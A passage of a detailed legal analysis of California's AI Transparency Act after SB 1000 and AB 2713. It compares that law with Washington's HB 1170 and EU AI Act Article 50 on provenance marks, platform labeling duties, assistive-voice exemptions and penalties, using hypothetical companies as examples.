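The section that sets the $50,000 penalty expires on that date, but the ban is in another section and has no end date. The general penalty section expressly excludes violations of the ban, and that exclusion doesn't expire either. From 2029, a false claim will therefore still be illegal under the Act but will carry no civil penalty of its own.

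The marker creates a new reason to lie about assistive status. A voice-cloning company popular with scammers could put "assistive" in its files so that a suspicious relative who checks a recording thinks a disabled person is speaking. The drafters may have thought that nobody would lie about this once there was no exemption to gain. Morrison Foerster likewise described the penalty as aimed at companies that falsely present a system as qualifying for the exemption.

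Government lawyers could still seek the general penalty in that case, for a defective mark rather than for the false claim. The mark must convey whether the system is mainly assistive, and a mark with the wrong answer arguably fails to do so. The company would reply that the Legislature excluded false claims about assistive status from that penalty, but the government has the better argument because a defective mark violates a separate rule. That argument wouldn't help against a company that marks its files correctly but lies in its advertisements, although California's general law on false advertising might.

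It is also unclear whether the penalty would still apply to violations committed before it expires. If a company lies in November 2028 and a city attorney sues in February 2029, the penalty section will no longer exist, and SB 1000 has no clause preserving it for earlier conduct. The Legislature could fix both problems by keeping the penalty in force for as long as the ban.

### What the marker could reveal in 2029

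Suppose Ruth's former student Daniel, who also has ALS, applies for a remote job in 2029 and sends a recorded introduction. His cloned voice sounds natural, and he hasn't mentioned his illness. The employer runs every applicant's recording through a free checking tool and learns that Daniel's audio came from an assistive system. The obvious inference is that he has a disability, though the result doesn't prove it. Employment law may forbid the employer from acting on that inference, but Daniel would have to show that the employer did so.

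Before 2029, a dedicated speech device can produce the same recording without a mark. The exemption therefore delays the privacy problem, but when it ends, the marker will make the problem more serious than Disability Rights California described.

The rule that a provider's tool can't show personal information without consent might help Daniel somewhat. He could argue that a fact pointing to his disability, in a recording of his own voice, is personal information. The provider would then have to include the fact in the mark but hide it in the tool. This would protect him only from people who use that tool, because other software could still read a mark in a standard format, and large platforms will have to let users inspect such data. The Act gives Daniel no way to leave the mark out.

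The marker could also affect people who speak to the government. SB 1159, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, lets public agencies use the Act's checking tools to look for AI in what they receive. It also protects people who use AI, including assistive technology, to take part themselves, as long as they do so at roughly an ordinary person's volume and frequency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). This protection depends on how a person uses AI, so it covers Ruth even if her voice comes from a general service that SB 1000 doesn't exempt.

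If Ruth sends a recorded comment to her city council, the marker might stop a clerk from dismissing it as machine-made, but would also tell the clerk something about her health. Oakland Privacy, which opposed SB 1159, warned that officials probably could not identify AI comments accurately without violating people's privacy. It pointed out that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). An alias offers less protection if the recording reveals a disability.

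A different marker could show that a system had read out words supplied by its user. The clerk would then know that the software hadn't written Ruth's comment. The marker wouldn't suggest why she used the software, because audiobook narrators and video makers use such systems too. It wouldn't prove that Ruth was the person typing, but neither does the marker in SB 1000. The new marker also wouldn't help someone whose mark names a company that makes only speech aids, because the company's name would still suggest the reason.

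## A marked video posted on a large platform

Heron, the imaginary AI company, has added a video generator. On January 4, 2027, someone uses it to make a ten-second clip of a burning ferry and posts it as eyewitness footage on Pelican, an imaginary social network with five million monthly users. The file carries a signed C2PA record and an invisible watermark. People scrolling past can't see either one, so they will learn nothing from the marks unless Pelican's software reads them.

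The platform rules in AB 853, as amended by AB 2713, require Pelican to do that from January 1, 2027, at least for the signed record. Pelican is well above the threshold of two million monthly users, though the definition CalMatters reproduces doesn't specify whether those users must be in California. A messaging service counts only if a user can send something to more than 100 people at once, so many private chat apps may fall outside the rules.

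### From upload to screen

Section 22757.3.1, in the final text at GovBuddy, applies to the clip at each stage:

1. When the clip arrives, Pelican must detect whether provenance data is "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" it.
2. Pelican converts the clip into several sizes for different screens and connections. As far as is technically feasible, it may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature" from the clip.
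3. Pelican's interface must reliably indicate whether the data identifies the clip as "generated or substantially altered by a GenAI system or captured by a capture device". It must also make other facts "clearly and conspicuously available", including the name of Heron's system and whether the clip has provenance data or a digital signature.
4. Viewers must be able to inspect the system provenance data "in an easily accessible manner". Pelican can display the data, link to a site that displays it, or let people download it.
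5. If a viewer downloads the clip from Pelican, the ban on stripping covers that copy too.

Pelican could easily lose the record during conversion, because conversion creates a new file, and software that copies only the picture and sound omits the record. Pelican would struggle to argue that it did this unknowingly, since it has to detect the record first and its engineers know what their software discards. It would also have a weak argument that keeping the record isn't feasible, because software that supports C2PA can keep Heron's entry and add one for the conversion.

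Pelican could more cheaply store Heron's record on its own servers and link it to the post. It could then show viewers everything the Act requires. But the ban covers stripping data "from content", and the copies that Pelican streams would no longer contain the record. Pelican could argue that data "otherwise associated with" a clip still counts as provenance data. That argument is weaker for downloads, because a viewer who saves the clip and emails it to a newspaper would send a file without the record.

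The Act also doesn't specify the notice's design. A small "AI" icon that opens a panel with the system's name is probably conspicuous enough, but a line at the bottom of a collapsed description probably isn't. The interface must make clear "whether" content has provenance data, which could mean that Pelican has to put a notice on unmarked posts too. That would remind people that most posts have no provenance data, but a notice on nearly every holiday photo would soon be easy to ignore.

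"Substantially altered" has no definition either. If an AI editor blurs the background of a portrait, its provider probably has to mark the result, because blurring isn't one of the eight minor modifications. Pelican could decide that the blur isn't substantial and leave out the AI notice, but it would still have to let viewers inspect the data.

### AB 2713, the companion bill

The Governor of California announced on September 30 that one of the day's new laws would prohibit "the deletion of a digital watermark" and allow access to metadata. That description matches Wicks's AB 2713, which became Chapter 856, but the bill is much narrower because it binds only large online platforms. The person who posted the ferry clip could have deleted both marks without violating it. The bill's text doesn't contain the word "watermark", and AB 853 had already banned platforms from knowingly removing such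 marks.

Early versions of AB 2713 posted at CalMatters would first have made a nonsubstantive change to a rule about court pleadings, then raised the Act's penalty to $5,500. By April the bill dealt with copyright. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering a download of the content with its data attached, and copyright owners had privately told Wicks that this would encourage piracy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting users download the data without the content, and Wicks agreed. No group had registered support or opposition at that stage. The Assembly gave the bill final approval on August 28, 78–0.

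The table compares the final text with AB 853, as the California Legislature passed it in 2025.

| Subject | AB 853 | After AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data may be | Embedded in the content or attached to it | The same, or "otherwise associated with" it |
| What the interface must indicate | That data is available which reliably shows AI generation or camera capture | Whether the data or a signature identifies the content as AI-made, AI-altered or camera-captured |
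| Download option | The content with its data | The data alone, subject to copyright law, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content |
| Ban on stripping | Content uploaded or distributed | Also content that users download |
| Personal information | No special rule | No duty to maintain, display or offer it for download |
| Nonstandard data | Outside the detection, inspection and stripping rules | Outside the whole section |

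The change to the interface duty protects platforms from having to decide what is true. The committee's April draft would have required Pelican to indicate reliably "whether content was generated" by AI, which nobody can do for unmarked files. Under the final wording, Pelican must correctly report what the data shows. If a forger attaches a false record that passes Pelican's checks, Pelican does not necessarily break the Act by displaying it.

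The limit on the format of downloaded data is less useful. It should stop people from copying a record from one video to another, but anyone who downloads the whole clip should get Heron's record inside the file and can extract it.

The rule on personal information may also conflict with the ban on stripping. Suppose a signed record contains a journalist's name. Pelican doesn't have to keep the name, but changing a signed record normally breaks its signature, and Pelican may not knowingly strip the signature. The safest course is probably to leave the record intact in the file but hide the name on screen.

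### How SB 1000 changes what Pelican must read

A secret watermark that only Heron could read counted as provenance data under the old definition. AB 853 excused platforms from detecting it, but the separate duty to provide an interface had no express exception for nonstandard data.

SB 1000 created the exception by requiring a standard format in the definition. AB 2713 contains almost the same limit, so Pelican can ignore a secret watermark for two reasons. Becker's bill therefore gives AI companies a reason to use common formats, but it doesn't require platforms to read more kinds of marks.

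The new definition also covers records stored outside the file, which could add to Pelican's work. Suppose a messaging app removes Heron's signed record before the clip reaches Pelican, but the watermark survives and points to a copy of the record on Heron's server. That copy is in a standard format and is arguably "associated with" the clip. But Pelican would need Heron's decoder to find it, and could argue that the watermark doesn't follow a widely adopted specification. If that argument failed, Pelican might have to run dozens of companies' decoders on every upload. A court would probably accept the argument unless Heron had made its decoder freely available and other companies commonly used it.

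A smaller change in wording, from "or" to "and", could cause more trouble. The old definition covered authenticity, origin "or" history, while the new one covers a file's origin "and" its history of modifications. Some AI companies use a metadata tag that identifies a picture as AI-generated but lists no edits. Pelican could argue that such a tag isn't provenance data because it contains no history. That reading seems too strict, since a picture straight from a generator has no edits to list, and under the Act, information about the type of system is enough for *system* provenance data. But the argument matters because platforms and AI companies have been using different formats.

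### What happened to marked posts in tests

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported a test of the same route with an actual video. Reporters made the video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential naming Sora, and posted it with each platform's default settings. That month, Indicator reported a larger test in which it posted AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. It repeated the test with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026.

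| Test | Posts | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, posted to each platform | Eight | None kept the record or let users see it; only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 correctly labeled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third; Instagram labeled 15 of 105 |

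One clip can't show how often a platform labels AI videos. It is better evidence about stripping, because a platform's conversion software probably treats most uploads of the same type alike. YouTube's notice would also not have met the 2027 rules. Viewers had to open the description to see it, and it read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI or Sora.

In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled AI videos only if people had made them with its in-app tool. Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit.

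IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes much of the remaining failure in the March results to incompatible formats. IPTC is a standards body that maintains a widely used format for photo metadata, including a tag for AI-generated pictures. Meta's generator used that tag, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in C2PA records, using different versions of the C2PA standard. LinkedIn apparently read C2PA records but not the IPTC tag, and Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret Google's records.

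This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67%. LinkedIn recognized the files from OpenAI and Google, and Pinterest recognized those from OpenAI and Meta, so each recognized files from two of the three companies. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods. That would also promote IPTC's own format, but the advice is sensible because adding a second tag takes little work.

From January, a platform that reads only one format will be taking a legal risk, because the Act refers to "specifications" in the plural without naming any. C2PA's standard and IPTC's tag can both reasonably be called widely adopted, so Pelican should read both, including the different versions of C2PA that large AI companies use.

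The figures for advertisements look worse, but they are harder to interpret. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. The company flagged 3,379 of about 37,000 files as containing AI media, and only two of those disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it has an interest in showing that disclosure fails. But false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the result, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine files would produce only about 340 of these flags.

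The advertisers' tools may never have added any marks, so the study doesn't show that Meta ignored them. The Act has no exception for advertisements, so platforms will have to check them as they check ordinary posts.

### What platforms changed in 2026

Meta announced new labeling rules for Facebook and Instagram on December 2, 2026, less than five weeks before the Act's platform duties begin. Users must label realistic AI images, video and audio. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that if Meta detects AI in an unlabeled post, it will stop recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins a review. Meta's policy is stricter than the Act in this respect, because the Act doesn't require platforms to limit anyone's reach.

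Meta's policy may not be strict enough in other respects. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) explains that Meta exempts cartoons and other clearly stylized content. The Act has no such exemption, so Instagram will have to tell viewers if a cartoon contains a standard record from an AI system. Meta's policy page now refers to both C2PA and IPTC metadata, which should help with the problem that IPTC found in March if Instagram's software reads both. Before creators post, Instagram will also show them which AI signals it found. This is helpful, but the Act requires Instagram to give such information to viewers.

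Meta's policy also relies heavily on creators to label their own posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticized the company in a 2026 case for being "overly dependent" on such disclosure. The person who posted the ferry clip as eyewitness footage has a reason not to label it. The Act avoids this problem as long as Heron's record survives, because Pelican must read the record whatever the user claims. If the user removed the record before posting, Pelican may have nothing that the Act requires it to read.

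X is testing another method, automated labels that would explain how someone used AI in a post and why X flagged it (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). If X bases these labels on how a picture looks, they could catch unmarked fakes but would also produce false alarms. They wouldn't replace the duty to read standard data, because a guess that AI probably made a picture doesn't tell viewers what the file's record contains.

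TikTok, which labeled about a third of the March posts, joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Membership is a poor guide to a platform's performance, since Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were already on the committee when the Post found that none of the eight platforms kept the record.

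### Cameras, phones and recorders from 2028

Suppose a real ferry catches fire in March 2028, and a passenger films it on a new phone. People who have seen Heron's clip may assume that this video is fake too. The duties for device makers are meant to help the passenger show that a camera recorded it.

The phone must embed its latent disclosure by default, so the passenger doesn't have to find a setting before she starts filming. Because the disclosure is optional, she should be able to turn it off, for instance to film police at a protest without recording the exact time. The disclosure has to give the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date, but not her name or location.

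"Capture device" covers any device that can record photographs, video or audio, so it probably includes laptops, video doorbells and smart glasses as well as the cameras, phones and voice recorders that the Act lists. A company that only assembles devices isn't a manufacturer under the Act.

These duties are lighter than Heron's. A device maker doesn't have to include a unique identifier, offer a checking tool or make the mark hard to remove. SB 1000 and AB 2713 left all of this unchanged.

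Some devices already do more than the Act will require. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach a signed Content Credential to photos taken with the built-in camera app. Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera the same year, but suspended the service in September after a photographer found a flaw. The multiple-exposure function could combine a new shot with a picture the camera hadn't taken, and the camera would sign the result. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

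Revocation helps only if the software that checks a record also checks whether its certificate is still valid. If Pelican skipped that step, it could present a forged Nikon picture as "captured by a camera", which would probably breach its duty to indicate the origin "reliably". A signed video can mislead people even if the camera has no such flaw. Someone could play Heron's ferry clip on a large, sharp screen and film the screen with a signing phone. The phone's record would be accurate, since the phone did capture the video at that time, but viewers could easily take it as proof of a fire.

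Platforms must start identifying camera-captured content in January 2027, when some phones and cameras will already be signing pictures, so they can't wait until 2028 to deal with camera records. Instagram has introduced a "camera capture" label, but according to KBY Technologies it covers only photos and videos taken with Instagram's own camera. If someone uploads a signed Pixel photo in January 2027, Instagram will have to tell viewers that a camera took it.

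## The same generator under Washington State and European Union law

Heron's image and video generator has two million monthly users, including some in Seattle and Marseille. California requires Heron to put five facts in a hidden mark and offer a free checking tool. Washington State will require less. The European Union has similar marking rules, but it also places duties on people who use the generator for work.

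### Washington kept the threshold and dropped most of the rest

Washington's HB 1170 started as a close copy of California's SB 942. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1170* (2025) defined a covered provider in nearly the same words, including the threshold of a million monthly visitors or users. The legislature's *House Bill Report* (2026) describes a later version that still included a visible label and a hidden mark with the same list of facts as California's. A Senate committee then removed the checking tool and the detailed rules for hidden marks, according to the legislature's *Senate Bill Report*.

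According to *AI bills signed into law as Olympia's focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026), from the trade group Washington Retail, negotiations between the bill's sponsor, Representative Clyde Shavers, and business groups including TechNet improved the bill. Washington Retail moved from opposing it to being neutral.

Governor Bob Ferguson signed HB 1170 on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on February 1, 2027. The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), does not provide for a visible label, even an optional one. CITED pointed to Washington when it asked Becker to keep California's label option, but it was probably relying on an earlier version of Washington's bill.

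From February, Heron must include provenance data in the images, video and audio that its system creates or materially alters, as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". The data must let a user assess whether Heron's system was involved. HB 1170 doesn't list facts that the data must contain, and it doesn't require a checking tool. However, a watermark that only Heron can read wouldn't let users assess this, so Heron needs a public format or a public tool.

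Washington also requires the mark to be difficult to remove, but Heron can meet that requirement by using a commonly supported standard such as C2PA's. A signed record alone would therefore be enough, even though a screenshot removes it. The same choice would leave Heron in a weak position in California. Washington's rule gives companies more certainty, but the marks it allows may not last as long.

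The user threshold is the clearest difference between the two states' laws. Washington's law covers only systems that consumers can use for personal purposes and that have more than a million monthly users, so the two founders of the children's-book site have no duties under it. A Senate committee had proposed counting only users within Washington, but the final text omits that limit, so Heron's two million users probably count wherever they live. Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* calls the threshold "relatively clear", but HB 1170 has no rule for counting people who run a downloaded model at home.

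Washington also granted the business exemption that TechNet failed to get in California. HB 1170 doesn't apply to business-to-business uses, sales, licensing or distribution. If an advertising agency makes a commercial through Heron's business service, Heron can argue that Washington doesn't require a mark, even if a million people see it. HB 1170 has no rules for online platforms, model-hosting sites or cameras.

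### In Europe, providers mark and deployers label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the company that offers an AI system from the people who use it professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the two roles, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

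Under EU law, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The provider must mark the system's images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-made or AI-altered. This requirement applies regardless of how many users the system has, and it covers providers based in California that offer their systems in the EU.

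A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes. It must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. It must also disclose that AI wrote any text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

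Suppose an insurance company in Marseille uses Heron to make a realistic video of a ferry fire for an advertisement. Heron must mark the video, and the insurer must tell viewers that AI made it. The insurer can't rely on Heron's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so the ferry doesn't have to be real if it could plausibly exist. The insurer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower falls outside the definition. Deepfakes that are evidently satirical or artistic still need a disclosure, but it may take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

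The exception for personal use leaves a large gap. If a private person in Lyon makes the ferry clip and posts it as eyewitness footage, Article 50 doesn't require a label, even though the insurer has to label an advertisement that might fool a few viewers. Heron must still mark the clip, but Article 50 puts no duty on a social network that only carries it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines encourage such a network to preserve the mark and help users recognize AI-made content. California will require large platforms to do both from January. Separate EU rules may require the largest platforms to deal with the risks of such content.

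### The dates after the July amendment

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and came into force on July 27. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems without changing the substance of the transparency duties.

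The amendment gave some providers more time. If Heron offered its generator in the EU before August 2, it had until December 2, 2026, to start marking the output. That period has now ended, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) noted on the day. Deployers did not get this extension, so the insurer has had to label its deepfakes since August.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

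Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns those four words into practical measures. For images, video and audio, Heron would have to:

- attach signed, time-stamped metadata showing whether AI generated or altered the content;
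- add an invisible watermark;
- offer a way to detect each kind of mark, and show users which kind a result is based on;
- try to keep metadata marks already in files that people give it to edit;
- test its marks against ordinary changes, such as crops and screenshots, and against deliberate attacks.

Signing the Code is voluntary. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods comply, and the Commission expects it to compare them with the Code's. The Code lets a provider use a single marking technique if the provider can prove that the technique works at least as well as the usual combination.

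Some of the measures address problems that California's Act leaves open. The Code's rule on existing metadata would discourage Brushwork from replacing Heron's record with its own when it adds a helicopter to the ferry picture. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together better. They can use a common method for sending files to the right detector, put a public marker in each file that points to the right detector, or share one detector. Any of these should help a reporter who checks a Google picture with OpenAI's tool and gets "not detected".

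Newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers get unlimited free checks. Other users must also have free access, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for a very large number of requests if the detector is expensive to run. The Code also lets a provider process personal data where necessary to prevent abuse. California's Legislature left out such an exception despite TechNet's complaint, so Google's login requirement may be easier to defend in Europe.

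Text is harder to mark. The Code requires a watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 English words. It describes these watermarks as possibly less reliable and lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts for now. Uuk (2026) reported in the August *EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its AI model Claude. Companies are therefore starting to do what California's legislative staff in 2024 considered infeasible at scale, though that doesn't show how well the marks survive rewriting.

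The Code makes two allowances for models that people run on their own computers. The usual precautions for signing keys don't apply where the provider can't handle a key securely, as with Heron's downloadable model. Open-source developers can also use documentation instead of a license term to discourage people from removing marks. GitHub's coalition was right about that, but open-source AI systems still have to mark their output.

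### The three sets of rules side by side

| | California after SB 1000 | Washington's HB 1170 | EU's Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2026 for large providers; September 30, 2026 for the rest | February 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Who is covered | Producers of any generative AI system the public can access in California | Producers of consumer systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly users | Providers of any size; deployers using AI professionally |
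| Media | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Hidden mark | Five facts, in a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove | Data that lets users assess whether the provider's system was involved | Machine-readable mark; the Code normally calls for signed metadata and a watermark |
| Visible label | None | None | Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text |
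| Checking tool | Free and public | None | Provider must make detection possible; generally free under the Code |
| Minor edits | Eight listed edits need no mark | A longer list, with a test of whether the meaning changes | Standard editing and insubstantial changes need no mark |
| Assistive technology | Mainly assistive systems are exempt until 2029 | No special exemption | Under the guidelines, no mark if the technology only transforms a disabled person's own input |
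| Penalties | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | Set by the state's Consumer Protection Act; only the attorney general can sue under it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower |

The European maximum fine is much higher for a large company, but California's penalties can be harsher for a small one. If the children's-book company has yearly revenue of €200,000, the European maximum of 3% is €6,000. In California, it could owe more than that after two days without marks.

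### The same edit can need a mark in one place and not another

California's exception depends on the editing technique, while the EU's depends on whether the edit substantially changes the content or its meaning. Washington combines the two approaches. It lists minor edits but apparently exempts them only if they don't significantly change what people see or understand.

| AI edit to a real photograph | California | Washington | European Union |
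|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening a slightly tilted horizon | Probably needs a mark | Probably doesn't | Doesn't |
| Blurring the background | Probably needs a mark | Probably doesn't | Usually doesn't |
| Darkening a politician's skin | Probably doesn't | Unclear, because changes to color are on the list | Needs a mark |
| Removing a protester from a crowd | Needs a mark | Probably needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes the meaning |

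The European results are more sensible for these edits, but Heron's software can't reliably judge meaning. Heron could avoid the problem by marking every AI edit, which none of the three laws forbids. But people might then distrust a real photograph after a harmless correction.

Ruth, the retired teacher with ALS, would also do better under the European approach. The European Commission lists custom AI voices among the assistive technologies that need no mark when they only transform a disabled person's own input. This exception has no end date and depends on what the technology does with her words, whereas in California the outcome depends on whether the whole system is mainly assistive. Ruth's position would still be uncertain if she used a general voice-cloning service, because the Commission also lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice as content that needs a mark.

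### Whether one setup would satisfy all three

The August press release from Senator Josh Becker's office quotes the three experts who led the Code's work on marking. They said the European marking and detection rules "are aligned with CAITA's provisions" (CAITA is California's Act). Their assessment wasn't independent, because they also credited the Act with helping them write those rules, and Becker had worked with European officials on the Code.

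The claim is fair as a description of the general approach, since both systems rely on hidden marks, common standards and public checking. SB 1000, which Newsom signed after the release, brought them closer by covering small providers and AI-altered content. The claim is wrong if it means that a company that complies with one set of rules automatically complies with the other.

For images, video and audio, Heron could probably satisfy all three marking regimes with one carefully designed setup:

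1. It attaches a signed C2PA record containing California's five facts.
2. It adds a durable watermark that leads back to the record.
3. It keeps earlier records when someone edits a marked file.
4. It offers a free checker that needs no account, accepts files and web addresses, works with other software, and deletes each file after checking it.
5. It connects the checker to other companies' detectors by February 2, 2027.

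A setup that meets only one jurisdiction's minimum could fail elsewhere. A signed record without a watermark may be enough in Washington but would fall short of the Code's normal standard. Meeting the Code's minimum could still violate California's Act, because the Code only encourages providers to include the company and system names, makes the version number optional, and neither requires nor recommends a unique identifier. IPTC (2026) interprets the Code's optional provenance information as a reference to C2PA and related metadata, so a company that already uses C2PA could add the missing details fairly easily.

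Even the combined setup wouldn't cover text. If Heron adds a feature that writes a 600-word script for each video, it needs a text watermark and a matching detector in Europe, but not in California or Washington.

It also would not satisfy the insurer's duty to label a deepfake. The Code encourages Heron to offer a button that adds a visible label, much like the option SB 1000 removed. Heron now has a commercial reason to keep that button for European businesses, and could keep it for everyone else too. The Code's standard label has the letters "AI" as its main element, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking.

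To give journalists unlimited access to the checker, Heron may have to verify who they are, but California bars it from demanding unnecessary personal information. Heron could probably satisfy California by letting anyone make a reasonable number of checks anonymously and asking for identification only from people who want unlimited access.

A harder conflict may arise in 2029 for companies that make speech aids. California will then require their marks to disclose that the system is mainly assistive, which could reveal a user's disability. Under the Code, signatories are to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages, unless including it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. A company could argue that California law makes the disclosure necessary, but that argument is weak for a recording made and shared only in Europe. For such a recording, the company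 may need to omit the assistive marker or leave the recording unmarked under the European exception.

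## Penalties, enforcement and possible legal challenges

The two founders of the children's-book site start marking every picture on September 30, 2026, but don't put a checking tool online until October 30. At $5,000 for each of the 30 days without a tool, they could owe $150,000, plus the legal fees of whichever public office sues them.

### How the penalty adds up

The Act sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, each day that a covered provider, large online platform or device maker is "in violation of this chapter" counts as a separate violation. The Act has no maximum penalty, warning period or exception for honest mistakes. It also does not expressly allow a judge to choose a smaller sum, so the founders would owe the same daily amount as Google.

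A full year of penalties would total $1,825,000. The total probably can't grow much beyond that, because California generally gives the government one year to sue for a statutory penalty. That amount would be negligible for Google but would put the founders' company out of business.

If the founders had neither a tool nor marks, a government lawyer might count two violations a day and ask for $300,000. But the phrase "in violation of this chapter" supports counting only one a day, because it describes whether a company is in violation, not how many duties it has neglected.

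Counting each unmarked file as a violation would increase the penalty much more. The Act requires a mark in "any" image the system creates, so each unmarked image arguably violates it. If the site made 20,000 unmarked images in a month, the penalty would be $100 million instead of $150,000.

California courts have counted this way under other laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of separate marketing communications. But the laws in that case allowed up to $2,500 per violation, and the trial judge had chosen $1,250. The Act's amount is fixed, which makes it harder to believe that the Legislature wanted a penalty for every file. The Legislature probably chose days as the unit for covered providers, since the daily rule names them. This isn't conclusive, because the daily rule would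 still be useful for penalizing a missing tool even if files counted separately.

The founders could also argue that the penalty is unconstitutionally large. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities owed a penalty of $100 a day, which had reached $17,300. The California Supreme Court held that the penalty was excessive in that case, partly because it was mandatory and could keep growing. A small company that was late with a checking page would have a similar argument, but a large company that ignored the Act for a year would have a much weaker one.

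### Who can sue

The attorney general, any city attorney and any county counsel can sue for the penalty. A local office may well sue first. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of "nudification" sites in 2024, a case the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited. The Act doesn't specify what happens if two offices sue over the same 30 days, though a court is unlikely to make a company pay twice.

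A government office that wins also recovers its reasonable costs and legal fees. Defendants have no such right, so a company normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. It might therefore settle despite having a decent defense.

The Act gives individuals no express right to sue, which is normal for the year's California AI and privacy laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identified only one new law with such a right, SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots.

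Individuals may still be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the violation. The law firm Cooley expected AB 2013, a separate law on training data with no penalties of its own, to be enforced this way (*California's New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency*, 2024). California's consumer privacy law expressly blocks suits of this kind, but the AI Transparency Act has no such clause.

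Few people could use this route successfully. Suppose a woman sends $3,000 to a scammer who has copied her grandson's voice with a system that adds no marks. She would have to show that the missing mark caused her loss, which would be difficult if she never checked the recording. Even if she could show this, the Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs recover only money that the defendant took from them, and the scammer, not the AI company, took her $3,000. A customer would have a better case if they had paid for a generator because its maker falsely promised that it added the required marks.

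### Licensees and hosting sites

The daily rule doesn't name third-party licensees or sites that host models for download. They still owe $5,000 "per violation", but it's unclear how many violations a long delay would count as.

Tidewater, the poster-app company that removed the marks from Heron's model, may owe only $5,000 if it ignores Heron's notice for 30 days. Heron owes $150,000, 30 times as much, if it learns about the missing marks and sends no notice for 30 days after its deadline. Tidewater would not get this lower penalty if it is also a covered provider, which is likely because its app is public. The private advertising agency that altered Heron's model for its own studio still would.

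SB 1000 deleted the clause, shown in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.4* (2026), that let government lawyers use the Act to get a court order against a licensee that refuses to comply. The attorney general can probably still get one under the Unfair Competition Law, at least against a business. District attorneys can use that law too, although the Act doesn't list them as enforcers.

For a hosting site, each model may naturally count as one violation. On that reading, a site that knowingly keeps 40 unmarked image generators available could owe $200,000, with no further penalty for keeping them up another month. A government lawyer would probably argue that each download is a new violation.

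### Lawsuits that began before SB 1000

Section 22757.4(c) ends any lawsuit filed before September 30 over conduct that SB 1000 made lawful, such as not offering a visible label.

If a city attorney had sued a large image company on August 31 over a missing label option, the claim would have grown to $295,000 by September 29, after 59 days without the option, and the case would have had to end on September 30.

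A company sued for relying on another firm's checking tool in August would have to prove that the arrangement met SB 1000's conditions for third-party tools. If one lawsuit covered both labels and marks, a judge would presumably dismiss only the label claim, although the clause refers to the whole "civil action".

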